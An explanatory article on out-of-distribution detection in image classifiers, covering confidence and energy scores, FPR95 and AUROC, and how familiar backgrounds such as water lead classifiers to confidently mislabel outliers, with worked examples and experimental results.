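# Shared Backgrounds and Overconfident Image Classifiers: How Surrogate Outlier Datasets Teach Rejection

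## Classifiers, unfamiliar images and how rejection is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a list fixed before training. In use, it also receives pictures that belong to none of those classes, and it still assigns each of them a class from the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify such pictures, so that a system can decline to answer or refer them to a person. An image that shows one of the classes and resembles the training images is in-distribution (ID). An image that shows none of the classes is an OOD image, or outlier, and the system should reject it.

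A typical failure is to label open sea as a ship. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a classifier on ten classes, including ship and airplane, and tested it on a second collection whose classes include sea and mountain. The classifier labelled sea pictures "ship" with an average confidence of about 0.6 and mountain pictures "airplane" with about 0.4. (The plot averages what the paper calls "top-10 confidences", so these may be the more extreme cases.) The correct answer for both was "none of the ten", which the classifier had no way to give.

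### Scores and thresholds

The obstacle lies in the classifier's last step. For an image $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, known as logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, with all of that total assigned to known classes. The closest a classifier can come to rejecting an image is to give every class the same probability, which is 0.1 when there are ten classes. This is why 0.1 is the ideal confidence on an outlier in the sea example. It is also the lowest possible confidence, because the largest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least 0.1.

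Softmax probabilities are rarely spread evenly in practice because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Suppose nine logits equal 0 and the tenth equals 3. The tenth class then receives a probability of $e^3/(e^3+9)$, or about 0.69. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

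Hendrycks and Gimpel nonetheless proposed the largest class probability as a score for spotting outliers. This is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or simply the confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

Rejecting low-confidence images works better than the noise result suggests, because in-distribution (ID) images tend to receive even higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. A ten-class classifier had a mean confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, yet a random ID image still scored higher than a random scene about 95% of the time. Rejection depends on the gap between the two groups, so a confidence of 0.6 on an image of open sea does harm to the extent that some real ships score 0.6 or lower.

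The rejector decides whether an image is in-distribution (ID) or an outlier. In its simplest form, it accepts $x$ if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Developers usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID images, commonly 95%, passes. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires no outliers.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score, which uses the logits before softmax rescales them. The energy of an image is

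$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

and the score is the negative energy, $-E(x)$, also known as the log-sum-exp of the logits. (The general formula has a temperature parameter, which Liu and colleagues recommend leaving at 1.) A short derivation connects the two scores: the logarithm of the confidence equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. Confidence therefore depends only on how far the top logit stands above the others. Add 5 to every logit and the confidence stays the same, while the negative energy rises by 5. In an example from the paper, an ID photograph and a picture of a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost impossible to tell apart. Their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

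Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, so unusual images should have high energy. This part of the case for the energy score is weaker because the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits. It does not directly fix their overall level, which is the extra information that energy uses. The score therefore has to be justified by measurements.

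### FPR95 and AUROC

Two measures dominate the literature. The first, FPR95, is the share of outliers that the rejector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Take 100 ID images and 100 outliers, and set the threshold so that 95 of the ID images score above it. If 60 of the outliers also score above it, FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better. In the notation of Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, adapted slightly:

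$$\text{FPR95} = P_{x \sim \text{out}}\big(S(x) > \lambda\big), \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ such that } P_{x \sim \text{in}}\big(S(x) > \lambda\big) = 0.95$$

The second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

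FPR95, which is measured at one strict threshold, can improve while AUROC, which measures the overall ranking, barely changes or gets worse. Averaged over six sets of outliers, Liu and colleagues' energy score cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% compared with confidence, but raised AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, it cut FPR95 from 59% to 53% but lowered AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

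Neither measure accounts for how common outliers are. If a rejector with an FPR95 of 60% processes 10,000 images, 100 of them outliers, it rejects 40 of the outliers but also 495 images that it should have accepted.

FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. The definition above treats ID images as positive, as Kim, Liu and Du all do. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and the widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treat outliers as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the rejector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

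### What an outlier can share with the training images

An outlier is usually defined only by its class, so a cow is an outlier for a classifier of cats and dogs. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this too coarse and divided an image's content into class features and background features. Class features, which they call "invariant", make the image a member of its class, such as a bird's color and the shape of its beak and claws. Background features, which they call "environmental", only tend to accompany the class, as water accompanies waterbirds.

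For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, the split gives four cases:

| | Background familiar from training | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
| Class features present | Waterbird on a lake: accept | Waterbird in a kitchen: accept |
| Class features absent | Boat on a lake: shared-background outlier | Cat indoors: conventional outlier |

The boat and cat examples come from Ming and colleagues, who call the boat a "spurious" outlier and the cat a "non-spurious" one. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same distinction. A shared-background outlier does not have to contain an object. Examples include an empty stretch of water and the open sea that Kim and colleagues' classifier labeled "ship".

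The upper right cell matters too, because a rejector that turned away every image with an unfamiliar setting would fail there. The two lower cells are less distinct than the table suggests. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that outliers generally share some background regions with ID images. Sharing a background is probably better understood as a matter of degree, with the conventional outlier as the limiting case.

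### The image sets

Most experiments train a classifier on one public image collection and draw outliers from others. CIFAR-10, which supplied the ten classes in the opening example, holds 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each, which Krizhevsky groups into 20 superclasses. The two share no classes, though some are similar, such as "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100. Stanford University's STL-10 also has ten classes, but its images are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, and only 5,000 of its training images are labeled. ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, gives researchers a larger test that needs only moderate computation. The full ImageNet collection has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

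Five image collections recur as sources of outliers. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Textures contains 5,640 images of 47 kinds of surface pattern. Places365 contains photographs of scenes in 365 categories. LSUN is another large collection of scenes, which researchers crop or shrink to the classifier's input size. iSUN, with 8,925 scene images, was first used for eye-tracking research. *DAVIS* (2026) still uses all five as standard outliers for CIFAR classifiers, including the shrunken version of LSUN. Zhang and colleagues had dropped that version from their benchmark because obvious artifacts in its images make detection trivial, so good scores on it deserve some suspicion.

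Two more datasets let researchers study a misleading cue directly. Waterbirds pairs two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, with water and land backgrounds in proportions that the experimenter controls. At a correlation of 0.9, 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 90% of landbirds on land. Ming and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with gender as the spurious cue instead of background. They trained a classifier to separate gray hair from other hair in a sample where 82.9% of the gray-haired people were men, then used bald men as outliers.

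### Near and far outliers

Benchmarks more often sort outliers by how closely they resemble the training images. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, called outliers near if they differed from the training images only in meaning, and far if they also differed visibly in style. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, as near, and Textures, Places365, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far. They could not sort outliers by meaning for ImageNet because its classes are so varied, so they
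instead used how hard each outlier set was for detectors.

Zhang and colleagues' AUROC figures for the two scores, in percent, show how much this matters:

| Training set | Confidence, near | Confidence, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 90.9 |

The gap for ImageNet-200 is wide partly because the groups were defined by difficulty. For CIFAR-100, the far outliers are supposed to be easier but are harder to detect with either score. Energy's advantage over confidence also shrinks here to two points at most, and disappears on two of the three near groups. Liu and colleagues' large improvement in FPR95 does not produce a clear lead in ranking.

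These groupings remain the common standard. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, use them to compare four ways of training a classifier, and find that the ordinary one (cross-entropy loss) detects near and far outliers most consistently. However, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that the popular outlier sets for CIFAR represent practical cases poorly because they are mostly far. They contain images such as bedrooms and towers, while CIFAR contains cats and cars. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) replaces labels with distances measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and the order of the outlier sets by distance then changes with the training set.

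None of these schemes isolates the background. A boat on a lake is far from a bird in meaning but shares its setting with the waterbirds in the training set. Places365 counts as far for CIFAR-10, but Ming and colleagues used pictures of land and water from the Places collection as their shared-background outliers for Waterbirds. CIFAR-100 counts as near for CIFAR-10 on the grounds that both show specific objects, although CIFAR-100 also includes the scenery classes "sea" and "mountain". A result on "far" outliers may therefore include many images with familiar backgrounds, and an average over the group will not show how the rejector handled them.

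### Why researchers use surrogates

A rejector can be trained on collected outliers, but no collection can include every possible one. A 32-by-32 color image consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255, so there are roughly $10^{7398}$ different images of that size. Most of them look like static, but as Kim and colleagues note, there are still far too many meaningful ones for any dataset to hold.

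A classifier can learn to recognize ships from a sample because the ships it meets later come from much the same source. Outliers are harder to sample, partly because there are so many possible ones and partly because they have no such common source. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich stress that developers may not know in advance which outliers a system will meet. Du gives the example of a vision system trained on road scenes that confidently mistakes a helicopter for a familiar road object. Few people collecting outliers for a driving system would think to include helicopters.

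Researchers therefore train on surrogate outliers, which are images or a network's internal features that stand in for the unknown outliers of deployment. A collection of them is called an auxiliary outlier dataset. Researchers hope that what a rejector learns from the surrogates carries over to outliers that were not in its training data, so a fair test must keep the surrogates separate from the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version of OpenOOD some classes appeared in both, which reduced the task to ordinary classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they built a new surrogate set by taking 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR. Because they separated the sets only by class, a surrogate and a test outlier may still have the same kind of background.

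## How a familiar background produces a confident wrong answer

A classifier that labels open sea "ship" has usually learned from its training images that ships tend to appear on water. Training gives weight to the water because it helps predict the label. The network combines evidence from the whole image, so enough water can produce a high "ship" score even when there is no ship.

### How the background gains weight

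Standard training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the training images, where $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$. The loss falls whenever the correct class receives more probability, no matter which part of the image the evidence comes from. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore expect a classifier to use any correlation between features and labels in its training data, even one that may later disappear or reverse.

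The very first training step already shows the effect. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the untrained classifier gives each of them a probability of 0.1. Let one of the network's features measure how much water a picture contains, with an average value of $a$ in ship pictures and $b$ in all the others. Each ship picture raises the weight that connects water to "ship", in proportion to the 0.9 of probability that "ship" should have received and did not. Each other picture lowers that weight, in proportion to the 0.1 that "ship" wrongly received. Ships make up a tenth of the data, so the net change is proportional to

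$$0.1 \times 0.9\,a \;-\; 0.9 \times 0.1\,b \;=\; 0.09\,(a-b)$$

The two effects cancel if water is equally common in all classes, but the weight on water grows if ship pictures contain more of it than the others. The ship's hull gains its weight by the same rule.

The water still matters once the classifier can recognize hulls, because two imperfect cues predict better than one. If a class feature alone gives 16% errors in a two-class task, adding an equally good and independent background cue can cut the errors to 8% (assuming bell-shaped features, as in the model described below). The background also helps in ordinary use, as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cars, which are common on roads and rare in water, and fish, for which the opposite is true.

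### How pooling adds up the background

Many image networks end with two simple operations. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of $n$ positions, each with a list of features $z_j$ that describes roughly the matching region of the picture. Global average pooling (GAP) averages these lists over all positions, and a linear layer with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ turns the average into the logit for class $k$. Because both operations are linear, their order makes no difference:

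$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\Big) + b_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(w_k \cdot z_j + b_k\big)$$

The logit is therefore the average of separate contributions from every position. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this property to draw class activation maps, which show how much each region supports a class. The average weights a position over water the same as a position over the ship.

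Suppose a ship covers 4 of the 16 positions in a grid and water covers the other 12. Each ship position contributes 10 to the "ship" logit and each water position contributes 6, so the average is $(4 \times 10 + 12 \times 6)/16 = 7.0$. With the other nine logits at 0, the confidence is $e^{7}/(e^{7}+9)$, or 99%. Water contributes less per position than the ship but covers three times as many positions, so replacing the ship with an unfamiliar object that contributes 0 lowers the logit only to $72/16 = 4.5$. The confidence is still 91%.

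Two further scenes, computed with the same numbers, make the problem worse:

| Scene | Total from object | Total from background | "Ship" logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on water | 40 | 72 | 7.0 | 99% |
| Open water, no object | 0 | 96 | 6.0 | 98% |
| Unfamiliar object on water | 0 | 72 | 4.5 | 91% |
| Ship in unfamiliar surroundings | 40 | 0 | 2.5 | 58% |

The classifier gives open water a higher confidence than a real ship in, say, a dry dock, so no confidence threshold can accept that ship and reject the water. The energy score doesn't help either, because the negative energy is also higher for the open water (6.02) than for the ship (3.05).

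Wang and colleagues write the same relationship in general form. If the object covers a share $\rho$ of the positions, the pooled feature is $\rho$ times the object's average feature plus $1-\rho$ times the background's average feature. In the example, $\rho$ is one quarter, and $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6$ again gives 7.0. The smaller the object, the more the answer depends on its surroundings. Their training method uses this property by pairing objects with unrelated backgrounds. Ye and colleagues similarly say that a network that responds strongly to background regions during training will also respond strongly to outliers with similar regions and become overconfident about them.

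The example simplifies in two ways. In a deep network, each position responds to a wide area of the picture, so a "water" position near the ship partly reflects the ship, and removing the ship would change that position's contribution too. The example also assumes that water supports only one class, and a background produces high confidence only when it favors one class over the rest. If water supported a second class equally, both logits would be 4.5 for the unfamiliar object and the confidence would drop from 91% to 48%.

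### A model with class features and background features

Ming and colleagues analyze the problem in a simplified mathematical setting, which they adapt from Rosenfeld and colleagues. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the first has probability $\eta$. An image $x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$ combines a list of class features $z_{\text{inv}}$ with a list of background features $z_e$, where $\tau$ is the process that turns both into pixels. Both lists follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions:

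$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The vector $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ contains the typical class features of class 1, and class $-1$ has the opposite values. The number $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ is the spread around those values, and the identity matrix $I$ means every feature varies independently and by the same amount. The symbols $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ describe the background features in the same way.

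The subscript $e$ stands for the environment. Class features behave the same way in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ may change. For a classifier of waterbirds ($y=1$) and landbirds ($y=-1$), an environment could be one nature reserve, with its own typical water and land scenes. (In the paper's experiments, water and land are themselves the environments, so the theory and the experiments do not match exactly.)

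By the paper's Lemma 1, the best linear classifier for a single training environment gives the class features the weights $2\mu_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ and the background features the weights $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. It therefore uses any background feature whose average differs between the classes.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by training on several environments and looking for an invariant classifier, whose weights are optimal in all of them. Lemma 2 shows that such a classifier may still use the background, even though the best background weights, $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, generally differ between environments.

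**Lemma 2.** Suppose that the number of training environments is no larger than $d_e$, the number of background features, and that the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Then there is a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1 and a positive number $\beta$ such that

$$\frac{\mathbf{p} \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

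If a classifier receives $z_{\text{inv}}$ and the single number $\mathbf{p} \cdot z_e$, its optimal weights are $2\mu_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ and $2\beta$, which are the same in every environment.

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ specifies a particular mixture of background features, and $\mathbf{p} \cdot z_e$ is how much of that mixture an image contains. In the proof, each environment adds one linear equation for $\mathbf{p}$, which has $d_e$ unknown entries, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than unknowns.

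Suppose two background features have averages of $(2,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in another, with a spread of 1. The best weights for the separate features are $(4,2)$ in the first environment and $(2,4)$ in the second, but the mixture $\mathbf{p} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an average of about 2.12 in both. A method that selects for stable evidence would therefore accept this mixture of background features just as it would accept a beak.

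**Theorem 1.** Take an outlier whose own content favors neither class. Formally, its features $z_{\text{out}}$ are perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The classifier of Lemma 2 then gives

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}\cdot z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

For any probability $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a background that produces it, namely one with

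$$\mathbf{p}\cdot z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

The formula no longer contains the object, only the background and the base rate of the classes. If 90% of the training images show waterbirds, the base rate alone gives an outlier with a completely neutral background a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird".

Now let $\beta = 1$, $\sigma_e = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. A confidence of 95% requires $\mathbf{p}\cdot z_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 19$, or about 1.47. Among waterbird pictures, $\mathbf{p}\cdot z_e$ has an average of $\beta\sigma_e^2 = 1$ and a standard deviation of 1. A boat photographed in the same surroundings has a background from the same distribution. The required value is 0.47 standard deviations above the average, so about 32% of such outliers exceed it. An outlier with the average background gets 88% confidence.

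Repeating the calculation for other confidence levels, and for a background that is twice as informative, gives:

| Probability of "waterbird" | Share of outliers above it, $\beta = 1$ | Share of outliers above it, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 95% |
| 95% | 32% | 90% |
| 99% | 10% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | 61% |

In this model, a classifier given only the background would be right 84% of the time for $\beta = 1$ and 98% for $\beta = 2$. The more useful the background is during training, the more confident the classifier becomes about outliers that share it.

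### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 proves that such outliers exist, which is a weak result on its own. A sigmoid of a linear function takes every value between 0 and 1 if its input can be any number, so every linear classifier with some weight on an unbounded background feature has such outliers. Lemma 2 is more surprising because it shows that the weight can remain after a procedure intended to remove it.

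The percentages in the table also assume that the backgrounds of outliers follow the same distribution as those of a known class. Real networks are not linear and real backgrounds are not Gaussian, so the theorem cannot predict how often a trained network will make the mistake, although experiments on Waterbirds do find high error rates. Real objects are also usually not neutral. A goose-shaped pedal boat would add evidence for "waterbird", and an object that resembled a landbird would subtract some.

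In the model, if the values above stay the same and the class features are exactly as informative as the background, a confidence threshold of about 62% accepts 95% of ID images. The FPR95, the share of shared-background outliers that also exceed this threshold, is about 88%.

A classifier that used only the class features would give each of these outliers a probability of exactly 0.5, the lowest confidence possible with two classes, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would reject them all. In this model, the error therefore comes from the weight on the background, not from the confidence score.

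### Why training need not find the class features alone

Training searches for low error, and the classifier that uses only class features often does not have the lowest. Lemma 3, which Ming and colleagues take from Rosenfeld and colleagues, makes the point in an extreme form. It states that a classifier based purely on the background has a lower error than the best classifier based purely on class features in every environment where

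$$\sigma_e\,\beta > \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e\,\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} \geq \Big|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big|$$

The first condition compares how clearly the two kinds of features separate the classes. Each side is the distance of a class average from the midpoint, measured in standard deviations. The second condition only excludes cases in which one class is so common that its frequency outweighs the evidence, and it always holds when the classes are balanced. Suppose $\sigma_e\beta$ is 1 and the corresponding value for the class features is only 0.8. The background classifier then has a 16% error rate, and the class-feature classifier has a 21% error rate. Choosing the classifier with the lower training error would therefore select the background classifier, which uses no features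 of the bird.

Lemma 3 compares two pure strategies, but a trained classifier can mix them. The formula for a single environment shows that when class features such as beaks and claws are much clearer than the water in the background, the optimal mixture still puts some weight on the water, though less than it otherwise would.

More varied training data could help in principle. In the linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, an invariant classifier relies only on class features if there are more environments than background features. They think this condition is unlikely to hold in practice, since images have many background features and datasets cover few environments. For nonlinear models, they construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on almost all training images but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in a sufficiently different environment.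 If the background's correlation with the label reverses there, this classifier can be wrong almost every time.

Invariant risk minimization is the best-known method of this type. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method's practical, linear version can miss the right invariances even on very simple problems. It can also do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

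These results concern training methods that compare environments. They do not rule out the more direct approach of changing the images so that backgrounds no longer predict labels. In the earlier calculation, this would make $a$ equal to $b$, and the water would gain no weight.

### High confidence far from all training data

Confident errors on outliers can also have a cause unrelated to the background or anything else in the picture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) identified it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It affects networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

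A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each one. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. The logit of class $k$ there is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ grows relative to the others, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. For two classes whose values of $v_k \cdot x$ differ by 1 and whose constants are equal, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 1$, 95% at $\alpha = 3$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$.

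The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) describe the exception in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If two classes tie for the steepest slope, the classifier's confidence in either one cannot approach 100%, but ordinary training does nothing to create such ties.

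Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem, which relies on scaling an input without limit, does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which puts most of these inputs outside the valid range. When they forced the pixels back into range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the inputs.

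The two causes operate in different places. Far-field confidence arises where there are no training images, while a picture of open sea may lie close to many pictures of ships. Another experiment in the same paper supports the distinction. Hein and colleagues trained a second classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, then compared its average confidence with that of the ordinary one:

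| Test images | Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | Classifier also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 |

Training on noise eliminated overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. A stronger version, which searched for the noise images most likely to fool the classifier, also left CIFAR-100 at 0.764. Low confidence on noise is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will treat realistic photographs. The experiment does not prove that shared backgrounds cause the remaining overconfidence, because CIFAR-100 also contains objects that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

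### Background pixels in generative models

Backgrounds also mislead a different type of detector. A generative model learns the probability $p(x)$ of images without using labels, and researchers hoped to reject any image with a low probability, or likelihood, under the model. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained such a model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the digits than to the clothing, and its AUROC was 9.1%, far worse than chance.

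The model predicts an image's pixels one after another and adds up their log-probabilities to get the image's log-likelihood. Black background pixels are easy to predict, and digits have more of them than clothes do, so digits tend to get higher likelihoods. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

As an invented example, suppose that each background pixel adds $-0.1$ to an image's log-likelihood. A shirt has 400 background pixels and 384 object pixels that add $-3$ each, for a total of $-1192$. A digit has 630 background pixels and 154 object pixels. The model predicts the digit's object pixels less well, so they add $-5$ each, but the digit's total is still higher, at $-833$.

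As a remedy, Ren and colleagues train a second model on damaged copies of the training images, in which they replace randomly chosen pixels (10% to 20% usually works well) with random values. The damage destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background. The new score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

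Here $p_\theta$ is the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model, and $x_S$ is the part of the image that shows the object. The approximation assumes that object and background are independent and that both models predict the background equally well, so the background terms cancel. In the invented example, if the background model adds $-4$ for each pixel of the shirt and $-5$ for each pixel of the digit, the ratio score is 384 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the shirt above the digit.

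The ratio raised AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6% for clothing against digits, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. However, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the assumption about equal background predictions is a constraint, and the method also has two settings to tune. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) explains the failure more broadly. It describes the "background likelihood" as a general bias toward simple images, and cites evidence that likelihood closely tracks how well an image compresses. Under this explanation, a large black background is one of several ways an image can be simple.

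Kim and colleagues cite Ren's paper and Ming's as evidence that networks misclassify outliers whose backgrounds overlap with those of the training images. Ming's paper supports that claim more directly, because Ren's explanation concerns likelihood, which backgrounds affect differently. The clothing pictures all have a black background, which dominates the likelihood but does little to push a classifier toward any one class. On the same pair of datasets, the confidence of an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 73%. Water, by contrast, misleads a ship classifier because it is common in one class and rare in most of the others.

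## Experiments that test whether the background is to blame

If familiar backgrounds cause confident mistakes, changing the background should change the classifier's answers. Some researchers have only recorded a classifier's mistakes, while others have changed how well the background predicts the class during training or moved the same object from one background to another. Most of these experiments measure how well classifiers recognize known objects, and fewer measure how well a rejector detects outliers.

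### Scenes mistaken for objects

The examples of sea labeled "ship" and mountains labeled "airplane" come from a plot by Kim and colleagues. They ran CIFAR-100 images through a WideResNet (a common convolutional network) trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-100 class, the plot shows the network's average confidence on the images it assigned to each of those ten classes. Kim and colleagues starred the CIFAR-100 classes whose backgrounds they considered similar to those of a known class, and these tended to have high confidence.

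This evidence is only correlational. Kim and colleagues did not alter any images or report a measure of how similar two backgrounds are. Sea pictures and ship pictures may also share a range of colors or a lack of fine detail. If the plot's "top-10" averages cover only the ten most confident images, they also don't show how common the mistake is, because ten sea pictures labeled "ship" would produce the same bar as ninety.

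### Changing how well the background predicts the class

Ming and colleagues controlled the link between background and class directly. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on versions of Waterbirds with correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They then tested it on empty land and water scenes and on conventional outliers from iSUN, LSUN and SVHN. With the energy score, FPR95 in percent (mean and standard deviation over four runs) was:

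| Correlation in training | Shared-background outliers | iSUN | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 15.3 ± 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 74.4 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 | 52.7 ± 13.7 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse. Their results for shared-background outliers are only weak evidence for this. The rise from 59.9% to 74.4% has a standard error of about 9 points if the runs are independent, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Nearly all of the rise occurs between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7.

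The trend is clearer for conventional outliers. On iSUN, the rise of 38 points is about four times its standard error. This is surprising because these outliers are supposed to have unfamiliar backgrounds. The threshold may partly explain this. At a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the birds appear on the "wrong" background and probably score lower than the rest. The threshold must be low enough to accept many of these birds if it is to accept 95% of ID images, and a lower threshold also accepts more outliers of every kind.

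In the top row of the table, where the correlation is 0.5, the background does not predict the class, yet the rejector accepted 60% of the shared-background outliers and only about 19% of the conventional ones. A learned link between water and waterbirds cannot explain that gap. Familiar scenery may raise the logits of both classes, which would give these outliers energy scores like those of familiar images.

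ColorMNIST, a simpler dataset, gives a cleaner result. Its classes are the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on colored backgrounds, and its shared-background outliers are other digits on the same colors. FPR95 was 5.4% when color and digit were unrelated, 13.5% at a medium correlation and 30.5% at a high one. The first two values had standard deviations below 2 points, so the increase is unlikely to be noise. In this dataset, most of the errors at high correlation depend on the learned link between color and digit.

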